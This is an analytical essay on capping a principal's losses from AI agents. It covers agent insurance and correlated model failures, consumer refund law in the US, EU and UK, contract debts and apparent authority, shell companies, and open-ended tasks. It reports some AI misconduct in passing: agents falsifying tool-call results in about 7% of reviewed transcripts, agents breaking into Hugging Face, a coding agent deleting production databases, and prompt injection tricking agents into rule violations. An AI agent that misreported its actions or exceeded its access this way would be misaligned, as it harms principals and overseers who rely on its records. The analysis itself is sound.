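A deposit that backs many promises may not cover them all. In the scheme described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), providers deposit a reserve in a smart contract and promise a fixed payout if their agent breaks a stated rule. In one example, the reserve is 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and each payout is 0.1 ether. The contract pays claims in the order users file them, so if 100 users have valid claims on the same day, only the first ten to file get paid. The others wait until the provider adds money, which it may never do.

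*STAKESURE* (2024) proposes a stricter arrangement for blockchains whose operators post stakes. Users buy in advance as much cover as they could lose, and if operators attack the blockchain, their forfeited stakes are used to compensate the victims. If the total cover sold never exceeds the stakes that operators would forfeit, there is enough to pay everyone at once. The same rule would work for agent providers, but few could afford a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover.

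Insurers normally hold much less money than they have promised to pay, because they expect only a few customers to claim at a time. That expectation is less reliable when many agents run on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

Suppose 10,000 firms each pay $20 a year for $400 of cover, so the insurer collects $200,000. In a normal year, 2.5% of the firms claim the full amount and the insurer pays out $100,000. But each year there is a 1% chance that a faully model update causes 75% of them to claim. The premium exceeds the average claim over all years, which is $12.90 per firm, but in the bad year the insurer owes $3 million. If it has only that year's premiums, it can pay about $27 on each $400 claim, and a firm that entrusted $500 loses $493, including its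 premium.

Selling more policies doesn't solve this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²,

where q is the chance of the shared failure, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims with and without it. In the example, the standard deviation of the average claim can't fall below about $29, however many firms join. If the firms' claims were independent, 10,000 policies would bring it down to about 62 cents.

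The insurer therefore needs extra capital, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or higher premiums. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, charging for severe losses as well as average ones raised the insurer's solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8% at one setting. The insurer counted as solvent if premiums alone covered its claims and costs. Fewer customers bought cover at the higher prices.

An insurer can also exclude shared failures. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier, at least for now. This protects the insurer but leaves the firm without cover for a failure it can do almost nothing to prevent.

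### Carelessness and disputes over the cause

Insurance also weakens the customer's reasons to be careful. Suppose the firm can monitor its trading agent for $10, which reduces the chance of a total loss of $500 from 5% to 1%. Without insurance, monitoring saves the firm $20 on average, so it is worth the cost. With $400 of cover, the firm saves only $4 and the underwriter saves the other $16, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for monitoring.

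The underwriter can make monitoring a condition of cover, but a lapse in monitoring may then void the claim, and the firm's worst loss is $520 again. The underwriter also has to know which precautions work. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally as saying that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has an interest in that conclusion because her company sells risk evidence to insurers, but it is plausible when the agent does the damage with access it was given.

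Under verifiable agent insurance, a user can deliberately cause a loss by tricking an agent into breaking a rule, then collect the payout. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept this because they think a well-built agent should resist such tricks. But those payouts come out of the reserve that honest users depend on.

An honest claim can still fail for lack of evidence. Across three sets of agent tests, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and actions in a structured form. The system also reported violations in about 7% of runs that had none. Even at the higher detection rate, about one valid claim in five would go unpaid, which is too often for a guarantee about the worst case.

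The agent's own account of what happened isn't reliable evidence either. The same paper cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. In verifiable agent insurance, software outside the agent signs a fingerprint of each record and sends it to the user, which makes later changes detectable. If the provider can't produce matching records within three days, the user wins the claim.

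With ordinary insurance, the dispute is often over which policy covers the loss. Cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026), and agents raise the question again. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) discusses a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in April 2026. An insurer could call that a cyber incident, a software error or a professional mistake, and each description points to a different policy.

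### Insurance on sale in 2026

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 offer cover specifically for AI. Insurers' public materials emphasise different risks:

| Insurer | Main emphasis |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Models that perform worse than promised or get worse over time |
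| Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market | False output and broader AI liability |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property claims and errors in technology services |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

Leung and colleagues coded insurers' public statements, not their contracts or the claims they paid, so the table can help identify which insurers to ask about coverage, but it doesn't confirm what they cover.

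Newer products deal with agents directly. Cowbell launched an AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms in November (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining losses with its own money. It has raised $10 million (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*), which would cover little of the losses if one failure hit many customers, unless larger insurers backed it.

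Liability insurance generally pays when someone else has a claim against the firm. To recover its own money after a bad trade, the firm needs first-party cover. Even first-party cover is unlikely to help with a $500 task, because the deductible, the amount the firm must bear before the insurer pays, would probably exceed the loss. The Agentic Risk Standard proposes underwriting each job separately, which would suit small tasks better, but its published results come from a simulated underwriter.

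Many firms rely on older policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in such policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims. For example, a cyber policy might cover "unauthorized access to a computer system", but it is unclear whether prompt injection counts.

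Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published one for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. A firm that counts on insurance to keep its losses within its stake should therefore check the exclusions, limit and deductible at every renewal.

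### Worst case or expected loss

Limiting the worst-case loss can rule out delegation that would benefit the principal on average. Xu and colleagues would let an agent act when the expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. They measure severe losses by the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which insurers call the tail loss.

Suppose the firm gains 3% on any sum it entrusts to an agent, and there is a 1% chance that the agent loses the whole sum. With $500 as the limit, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

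| Rule | Most the firm would entrust |
|---|---|
| The expected gain must exceed the expected loss | Everything it has |
| The tail loss must not exceed $500 | $2,500 |
| The largest possible loss must not exceed $500 | $500 |

The first rule does not determine a stake, because the gain and the expected loss both grow in proportion to it. Under the second, the worst 5% of cases consist of a 1% chance of losing everything and a 4% chance of losing nothing, so the tail loss is a fifth of the sum. Entrusting $2,500 instead of $500 raises the expected profit per job from $10 to $50, so a firm that uses the worst-case rule forgoes $40 of it.

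This calculation assumes a 1% chance of failure, but nobody knows the real figure. If it is 5%, the tail loss on $2,500 rises from $500 to the full $2,500, and the firm loses $50 per job on average. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, the firm would need to see 299 jobs in a row without a failure. Those jobs would also have to resemble future ones, and an attacker who finds a working prompt injection can make future jobs different. The firm may also have to restart the count when it adopts a new version of the model.

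Insurers can sometimes price a risk with little data. Trout and colleagues point out that by the 1970s insurers had priced nuclear power risks with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data. But they expect models based on past claims to lag behind AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They propose testing each agent to help set premiums.

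Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims to work from, so they assigned losses to agents' actions using fixed rules and public incidents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 assignments, but Xu and colleagues warn that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Their estimates seem more useful for deciding where to intervene. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, the tail loss fell by 72% when actions were reviewed only if the expected saving exceeded the cost of review. Only 18.8% of the tasks needed review.

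A small firm should probably base the amount it puts at risk on the worst case, because it can work out what it can afford to lose without knowing anything about the agent. It can then use expected loss to help decide whether a job within that limit is worth doing. An insurer with thousands of customers has better reason to rely on averages, provided it holds enough capital to cover a failure that affects many of them at once.

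### Budgets tied to test results

A firm could also base the stake on how well the agent does in tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) describes adversarial tests of whether agents obey constraints, reject fabricated information and respond properly to ethical conflicts. An agent's lowest result determines its budget, so a strong result on one test can't make up for a weak result on another.

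Suppose an agent needs at least 0.5 on every test for a $100 budget, 0.7 for $500 and 0.9 for $2,000. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.74 gets $500. Baxi also reduces scores over time to force retesting. If they decay by 1% a day, this agent's lowest score falls below 0.7 within six days, and its budget drops to $100.

Baxi argues that robustness needs its own tests because it hardly correlates with general ability. The evidence is Baxi's earlier studies of seven to nine models, too few to rule out a sizeable correlation. Baxi also hasn't calibrated the score thresholds, and the system accepts only tasks whose results a program can check.

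The paper proves that an agent's exposure never exceeds its budget, but it defines exposure as the total penalties on the agent's open contracts, which may be less than its principal could lose. The proof relies on the system enforcing the budget, not on the tests predicting behaviour, so it holds for any test scores, even if an agent gets a larger budget by cheating. Enforcement may be difficult when a budget shrinks. If the agent has $500 committed when its limit falls to $100, the $500 stays at risk until those contracts end.

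## What the law adds to or removes from a principal's loss

The law protects many ordinary payments much as insurance would, but without a premium, so a principal can sometimes recover money its agent has spent. But the law can also hold the principal to contracts its agent accepted, and the resulting debts can exceed all the money the agent ever controlled. A refund adds to the compensation R, and a debt adds to the loss L.

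Most refund rights belong to consumers, so the firm with the $500 task has fewer of them than its owner has when shopping for the household.

### Refunds in the United States

Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule, a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers depends on how soon they report the problem:

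- **Within two business days** of learning about the loss or theft of a card or other means of access, the consumer owes at most $50.
- **Later than that**, the consumer owes at most $500, and only if the bank shows that prompt notice would have prevented the later transfers.
- **More than 60 days** after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, the consumer has no fixed limit on further transfers that a report would have prevented.

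Suppose a thief takes $400 in the two business days after a consumer discovers the theft, and another $900 before the consumer tells the bank a week later. The consumer owes the smaller of $500 and $50 + $900, which is $500. Reporting within those two days would have reduced that to $50. The bank can't charge more even if the consumer was careless.

Regulation Z limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the cardholder owes nothing if an unauthorised person orders online using only the details printed on the card. *The Next AI Frontier*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that card networks also promise "zero liability" for unauthorised payments, subject to conditions. The bank that issued the card can often pass the loss on to the seller through a chargeback,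 which reverses the payment.

Regulation E doesn't protect the firm's business account, but the $50 limit in Regulation Z applies to a business credit card. A company with ten or more employee cards from the same issuer can agree to different terms.

Payments directly from the firm's bank account fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, explains that if the bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, a payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. However, section 4A-202 requires the bank to follow the customer's written restrictions on which payments to accept, unless they conflict with the account agreement. If the firm gives its bank a written limit of $300 per payment, the limit can have legal force that an instruction to the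 agent lacks.

### Whether an agent's payment is unauthorised

These limits don't help if the law treats the agent's payment as authorised. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes Regulation E, which defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the means of access to, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

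The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies that exclusion when a family member or co-worker exceeds their authority, and makes the consumer fully liable. If the same rule covers AI agents, a consumer whose agent spends $900 instead of the permitted $100 bears the whole $900.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats this as an open question, partly because the rule was written for people. But arguing that software isn't a "person" may not help the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer arguably made the payment. If the company running the agent is the relevant person, the consumer gave that company access.

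A consumer has a better argument that a payment was unauthorised if someone attacked the agent. Both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or other means of access by fraud. The official comment on credit cards also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A seller who plants a prompt injection may cause a payment without obtaining the card, so the credit card wording seems to favour the victim more. No regulator has confirmed that reading.

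Lawyers disagree about how much liability banks face. Lande (2026) warned in January that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. Goodwin thinks the dispute between users and banks is largely settled in the banks' favour. Goodwin's reading fits the regulation's text better when an agent simply exceeds its instructions, but a hijacked agent is a harder case. The Center for Data Innovation has called on the CFPB to clarify that consumers who use agents keep their rights to have errors corrected.

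Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents as of November 2026. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, also reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

Card networks have moved faster. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by an agent payment provider and create no separate dispute procedure. Goodwin adds that Visa requires these providers to register, verify users' instructions and enforce the limits users set. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that protects cardholders against incorrect AI purchases. That protection could be valuable, but a firm would need to check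 the exclusions before relying on it.

A consumer can also dispute a credit card charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This helps if the seller delivers an empty file, but not if the agent chooses the wrong file. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends a $5,000 holiday budget on non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, avoids some of this uncertainty by asking the user to approve each purchase, but that approval also makes it harder to claim later that the purchase was unauthorised.

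### Refunds in the EU and the UK

Under Article 73 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (Directive 2015/2366), the bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Article 74 lets it charge the customer up to €50 if the payment involved a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument. The customer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or broke the security rules intentionally or through gross negligence. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 set the limit at £35.

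The European limit is less certain than the American one because it has an exception for gross negligence. A bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent a full set of banking passwords was grossly negligent and has lost the protection. But if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, which usually means two separate proofs of identity, Article 74 makes the customer liable only if the customer acted fraudulently.

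Whether a payment is authorised depends on the customer's consent, and Article 64 lets the bank and the customer agree on how that consent is given. If they agree that a valid credential is enough, a payment may count as authorised even if the agent ignored its instructions. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons sees the same problem in UK law, where the central question is when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority.

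The directive also allows refunds of some authorised payments. Under Articles 76 and 77, a customer has eight weeks to claim one if the seller initiated the payment, the authorisation did not state an exact amount, and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. This could help a consumer who approves "up to €500" for something that normally costs €50. But a business may not have this right, because Article 61 allows banks to exclude it in contracts with business customers.

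Governments have begun to consider agents specifically. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) discusses agents that choose and pay for products. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Treasury is asking whether existing ideas of authentication, consent and liability still work. The consultation closed in October, and Chargeflow found no government response by mid-November.

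The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every contract, only some or none. An agent's provider would also have to disclose payments from sellers and get the consumer's confirmation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses that the proposal is not yet law and would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

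### How a $90 payment can create a $990 debt

Even a complete refund of an agent's payments would leave the principal with any debts the agent has created. Suppose the firm's agent has a $500 wallet, pays $300 for the dataset, and then needs about $120 of computing time. A provider offers the same machines for $90 a month on a twelve-month contract, and the agent accepts because this looks $30 cheaper. The contract's full price is $1,080.

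The agent has spent $390, which is within its spending cap. If the contract is binding, the firm still owes eleven payments of $90, or $990. It has $110 left in the wallet, so it must find the other $880. Its total cost is $1,380 instead of the $500 it accepted. A budget check would have blocked the contract only if it had reserved all twelve payments.

The provider may not be able to collect the full $990 if the firm refuses to continue. Courts usually expect a seller to limit its losses, for example by renting the machines to someone else. But the contract may let the provider charge interest and legal costs, so the firm could also owe more than $990.

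A consumer in the EU can normally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days under the Consumer Rights Directive, but must pay for any service they asked to start in the meantime. The firm does not have this right because it is a business.

### Why a private limit may not bind the provider

A person who acts for someone else can bind them through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each (DWT's example). It can also be implied, as when an agent needs some discretion to place a regular grocery order.

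Apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes because of something the principal has done. Suppose a firm makes an employee its purchasing manager but privately forbids contracts longer than a month. A supplier who doesn't know about the restriction can probably hold the firm to a twelve-month contract. The firm may have a claim against the employee, but it still owes the supplier.

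These rules fit software awkwardly because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, so someone else must be liable for what they do.

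A firm can't escape a contract merely because its agent isn't a person. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no human saw the terms. The Act's official comments describe such programs as tools whose users are generally responsible for the results.

Courts also judge agreement mainly by how each side's words and conduct reasonably appear to the other. The computing provider sees an order with valid payment details and a click on "accept", but it can't see that the agent was instructed not to sign contracts longer than a month. Treating the program as the firm's tool therefore leads to much the same result as apparent authority.

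A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, so the airline refused his request.

Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct policy elsewhere on the website, finding that he had no reason to trust one page over another.

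The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also rested on negligent misrepresentation, not on a contract the chatbot had made. But a correct policy on the airline's website did not protect the airline, so an unpublished limit in an agent's instructions is unlikely to protect the firm.

### Correcting an agent's mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets some people cancel mistaken electronic contracts. Suppose a consumer types 11 instead of 1 into a seller's automated ordering system, which offers no chance to review or correct the order. The consumer can cancel if they promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have not benefited from them. A contract can't remove this right.

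The section covers only a mistake that an individual makes when dealing with another party's program. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* treats it as a powerful remedy for errors by shopping agents, such as ordering 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. But if the buyer's own agent orders 100 mugs on its own initiative, no individual has made that kind of mistake. A consumer might argue that the agent belongs to the company that supplies it, but it's unclear why this would let the consumer cancel a contract with a separate seller.

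The firm can't use that rule anyway, because a company is not an individual. It may be able to use another part of section 10, which applies when the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other does not, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. The firm could agree with a provider that both will compare the contract's length and total price with a signed order before accepting. But it would have to arrange this in advance, which is difficult with strangers.

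Otherwise the firm has to rely on the general law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood explain, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if all of these are true:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract.
- It had a material effect that harmed the mistaken party.
- That party did not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other party knew or should have known about it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

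The computing contract probably fails the last two. Many firms rent machines for a year, so the provider has no reason to suspect a mistake. A court might also decide that a firm accepts the risk of errors when it lets software sign contracts.

An absurd price would strengthen the case for undoing a trade, but even that may not be enough. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange had reversed automated trades made at about 250 times the market price after a fault in its system. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that reversing them broke the exchange's contract with the trader who had profited. The court looked at what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found he did not know that anyone would trade by mistake. The American test also covers what the other side should have known, so it may be more forgiving to the party that made the mistake.

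### Publishing the agent's limits

The firm can try to prevent the problem by telling sellers what its agent may agree to. A seller who knows that the agent lacks authority can't reasonably believe otherwise. The notice might state that the agent can commit the firm to at most $120 for computing, including all future payments, and that anything more needs a named manager's signature.

The wording of a limit has to cover the whole commitment, because a limit of $120 per payment would allow every $90 instalment of the twelve-month contract. AP2's signed mandates can show a seller what the user authorised, but a mandate that limits only payments would also allow the contract.

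The notice must also reach the provider before the provider accepts the order. A page on the firm's website may not count if the provider has no reason to visit it. Sending the limit with every order is better, though the provider might claim its system had no field for it. The firm should therefore deal only with providers whose software acknowledges the limit.

The agent could undermine the notice by telling the provider that the limit has been raised. With a human agent, this usually wouldn't create apparent authority, because the provider's belief must come from something the principal did. That rule is harder to apply if the law treats the agent's messages as the firm's own. The notice should therefore state that only a separately signed message from the manager can change the limit.

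Finally, the firm can lose its protection if it discovers the contract and keeps using the machines, because a court may decide that it has accepted the agreement. Even if the court finds no contract, the firm may owe a reasonable price for the computing it used.

### Writing a limit into the contract

A liability clause could cap the customer's total obligation, including all fees, at $200. If the final contract includes the clause, it limits what the customer owes under that contract even if the agent misunderstood the contract's length.

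A clause capping what the principal owes is hard to get into the contract, because cloud providers normally offer standard terms that the agent can only accept or reject. These terms often limit the provider's liability but leave the customer responsible for its bills. Even if an agent negotiates a $200 cap, it could later remove the cap by accepting updated terms.

A clause limiting liability binds only the parties to the contract. If a firm's agent uploads customer records to the provider, the customers can still sue the firm. Courts commonly refuse to enforce limits on liability for fraud, and the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

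The firm could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent, but liability clauses may also limit what it can recover there. Stern and Greenwood found that many suppliers of language models put much of the liability on the companies that build agents with those models. Those companies then have a reason to pass it on to their customers. The Consumer Bankers Association says that legal costs and arbitration clauses make small claims hard to pursue.

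Even without such a clause, the result is uncertain. Goodwin notes that a dispute over whether an agent exceeded its authority depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight within every stated limit but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, but the firm can't count on that argument succeeding.

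### A company that holds only the stake

The firm can also form a separate limited company, put $500 into it and have the agent act only for that company. If the agent accepts the twelve-month contract, the company owes the $990. Once the company has paid its last $110, the provider normally can't collect the rest from the firm.

This is the strongest of the legal limits because it doesn't depend on what the agent signs. It covers debts for computing, licences or legal costs in the same way, and the provider doesn't need to know about the limit. But it can fail in several ways:

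- The agent signs in the firm's name or uses the firm's existing cloud account.
- The provider asks for a guarantee, and the firm gives one.
- The firm adds more money to keep the project going.
- Someone sues the firm for its own conduct, such as giving the agent customer records without proper safeguards.
- A court ignores the separation between the firm and the company.

American courts sometimes ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners put too little money into it or neglect its formalities. In *Kinney Shoe Corp. v. Polan* (1991), a federal appeals court held Lincoln Polan personally liable for the debt of a company he had formed to hold a lease. He had put no money into the company, and it had elected no officers and held no meetings. English courts are more reluctant to ignore the separation, and under *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) they generally do so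 only when someone uses a company to evade an existing legal obligation.

The firm's company would have $500, its own account and its own records, which would put it in a better position than Polan's company. But it would still be deliberately small, and a provider could argue that $500 was never enough for the contracts the company's agent could sign. That argument would be weaker if the provider knew how little the company had, so combining the company with a published limit is safer than using the company alone.

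Here is how the devices change the firm's largest total cost, including $300 for the dataset but excluding interest, legal fees and the cost of forming a company:

| Arrangement | Largest total cost |
|---|---|
| A $500 wallet and a binding twelve-month contract | $1,380 |
| The provider knew of the $120 limit, and the firm stops using the machines after a month | $390 |
| The contract limits the customer's total computing costs to $200 | $500 |
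| A separate company holds $500, and the court respects the separation | $500 |
| The same company, but the firm guaranteed the contract | $1,380 |

The cost of forming the company counts towards the stake. If formation costs $150, the firm can put in only $350, which isn't enough for both the dataset and a month of computing. Running costs can be higher. California, for example, charges most limited liability companies at least $800 a year. A separate company therefore makes sense for a firm that will use agents for many tasks, although all the tasks then share the same pool of money.

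For a single $500 task, the firm would do better to avoid contracts that can create debts. It can buy prepaid computing from a provider whose terms stop the service when the balance reaches zero, and have a person approve those terms before the agent starts.

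## Where the limits fail on open-ended tasks

Prepaid computing suits the $500 task because the firm knows in advance what it needs to buy. Many jobs people want to give agents are less definite. Suppose the image classifier is finished and the firm asks its agent to find paying customers for it. The firm gives the agent $500, a browser, the company mailbox and access to the cloud account. The agent might buy advertisements, offer discounts, book a stand at a trade fair, promise a new feature or hire a freelancer.

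A task is open-ended if nobody can specify its actions, counterparties or measure of success beforehand. Buying the dataset was slightly open-ended, because the seller was a stranger. But the firm could still specify everything the agent was allowed to do, which was to pay the seller once, up to $300. Finding customers is open-ended in all three respects.

When an agent tries an action that nobody listed, a budget check has no maximum cost to reserve. The software must either refuse the action, which restricts the agent to listed actions, or let it through unchecked, which gives up the limit on losses. The risk comes from the powers that a firm grants because it can't tell which ones the agent will need, not from the open-ended goal itself. An agent that can only hand over text can work on even a very vague goal at almost no risk.

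### What agents lose from a fixed sum

Some losses on open-ended tasks stay within the stake because the agent only makes poor use of money it already holds. Trading contests give the clearest figures on these losses. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks in late 2025. The models received only numbers, such as prices and trading volumes, and made a decision every two or three minutes without human help. They could also trade with borrowed money.

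Four of the six AI models lost money. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, OpenAI's model lost $6,267, while the winner, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, gained $2,232. Together the six lost about 28% of their $60,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for the four losers, which would put the total loss at about 30%. Google's Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its loss.

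A later round used American technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models each entered four contests, starting each contest with $10,000, and made a profit only 6 times out of 32. Together they lost about a third of their $320,000. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, returns over six weeks of live trading ranged from a gain of nearly 10% to a loss of 15.1%.

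None of these contests lasted long enough to show whether a model can trade well. A blogger who tracked 11 such contests found at least one profitable model in each, though the median model made money in only two. The contests do show that the instructions determine little of how a model trades. Under the same prompt, one model in the later Alpha Arena round made 158 trades and another made 1,418.

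Running a shop is a more open-ended task than trading. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the company's chat system.

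The first version lost money. Anthropic reports that the steepest loss came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items. For a while it told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15.

The second version used newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London.

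Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put agents on both sides of a simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to buy one to three items, such as dishes from a restaurant, from a business that met one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a correct purchase at $20 leaves the customer $20 better off, and a wrong one at $18 loses the whole $18.

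Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it in 60 to 100% of cases. Customers' total gain also fell when agents saw 100 search results instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Ordinary code could probably reduce the bias towards early offers by holding offers back until three have arrived, but the agent would then decide more slowly and miss any offer that expired in the meantime.

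Newer models have since outperformed most of these models, so the loss rates may be out of date. The rates matter more for deciding whether to delegate than for the bound. A better agent would waste less of the stake, but a principal that has accepted losing the whole stake will not lose more than it accepted, whichever agent it uses.

### Goals too vague to write down

An exchange guarantee needs a checklist like the one the simulated customers had, but a goal such as "a relaxing family holiday" doesn't come with one. The agent has to translate the goal into terms that a seller or a contract can check, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything the agent leaves out.

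This failure occurs in Wagman's example of the $5,000 holiday on the wrong weekend. The airline's agent also made a counteroffer that dropped the checked bags without saying so, and the family's agent accepted it. The exchange guarantee fails, but the spending bound still limits the family's loss to $5,000.

Wagman proposes that mandates should record the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user accepts, and the conditions under which the agent must ask. "Nothing non-refundable without asking me" is a yes-or-no condition that is easy to check if sellers label their fares honestly. "Close to the beach" is harder because it has to be turned into a measurable limit, such as "within 800 metres". A hotel 700 metres from the sea but across a motorway would meet that limit and might still not suit the family.

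A checkable goal can also be the wrong goal. For example, the firm could define success as ten customers who each pay $50 a month. The agent could meet that target by promising each customer support that costs the firm $200 a month, and the firm would then lose $1,500 a month. The firm could ask an AI judge whether these are "good customers", but the judge's verdicts would be unreliable, as they are in escrow.

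### Stakes that refill

Suppose the $500 runs out before the agent has found a customer. The agent reports that two prospects are close to signing, and the firm adds another $500. Because this can happen repeatedly, the firm's total spending has no limit even though each payment does.

In the later Alpha Arena round, every model started each of the four contests with a fresh $10,000. Anyone who had backed a single model through all four would have put in $40,000, though no account ever held more than its starting sum plus any winnings.

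Even steady, moderate losses add up when the firm keeps refilling the agent's balance. If the agent loses a third of its money every month and the firm restores the balance to $500 each time, the firm loses about $2,000 in a year. Without refills, it would lose $496.

The repair is to count all payments into the account together. Let D be everything the firm has ever paid in and W everything it has taken out. If the balance can't go below zero and the agent can't incur debts, the firm's loss on the account is at most

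D − W.

The firm therefore has to keep D − W at or below $500 for the life of the project, including any follow-up project with the same purpose. The firm can put withdrawn profits back in, because withdrawing them lowered D − W by the same amount. The bank or ordinary code should enforce the rule, because the person who decides on a refill has usually just heard that success is near. Sometimes success will be near, and the rule will stop the project shortly before it would have become profitable.

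### Debts without a payment

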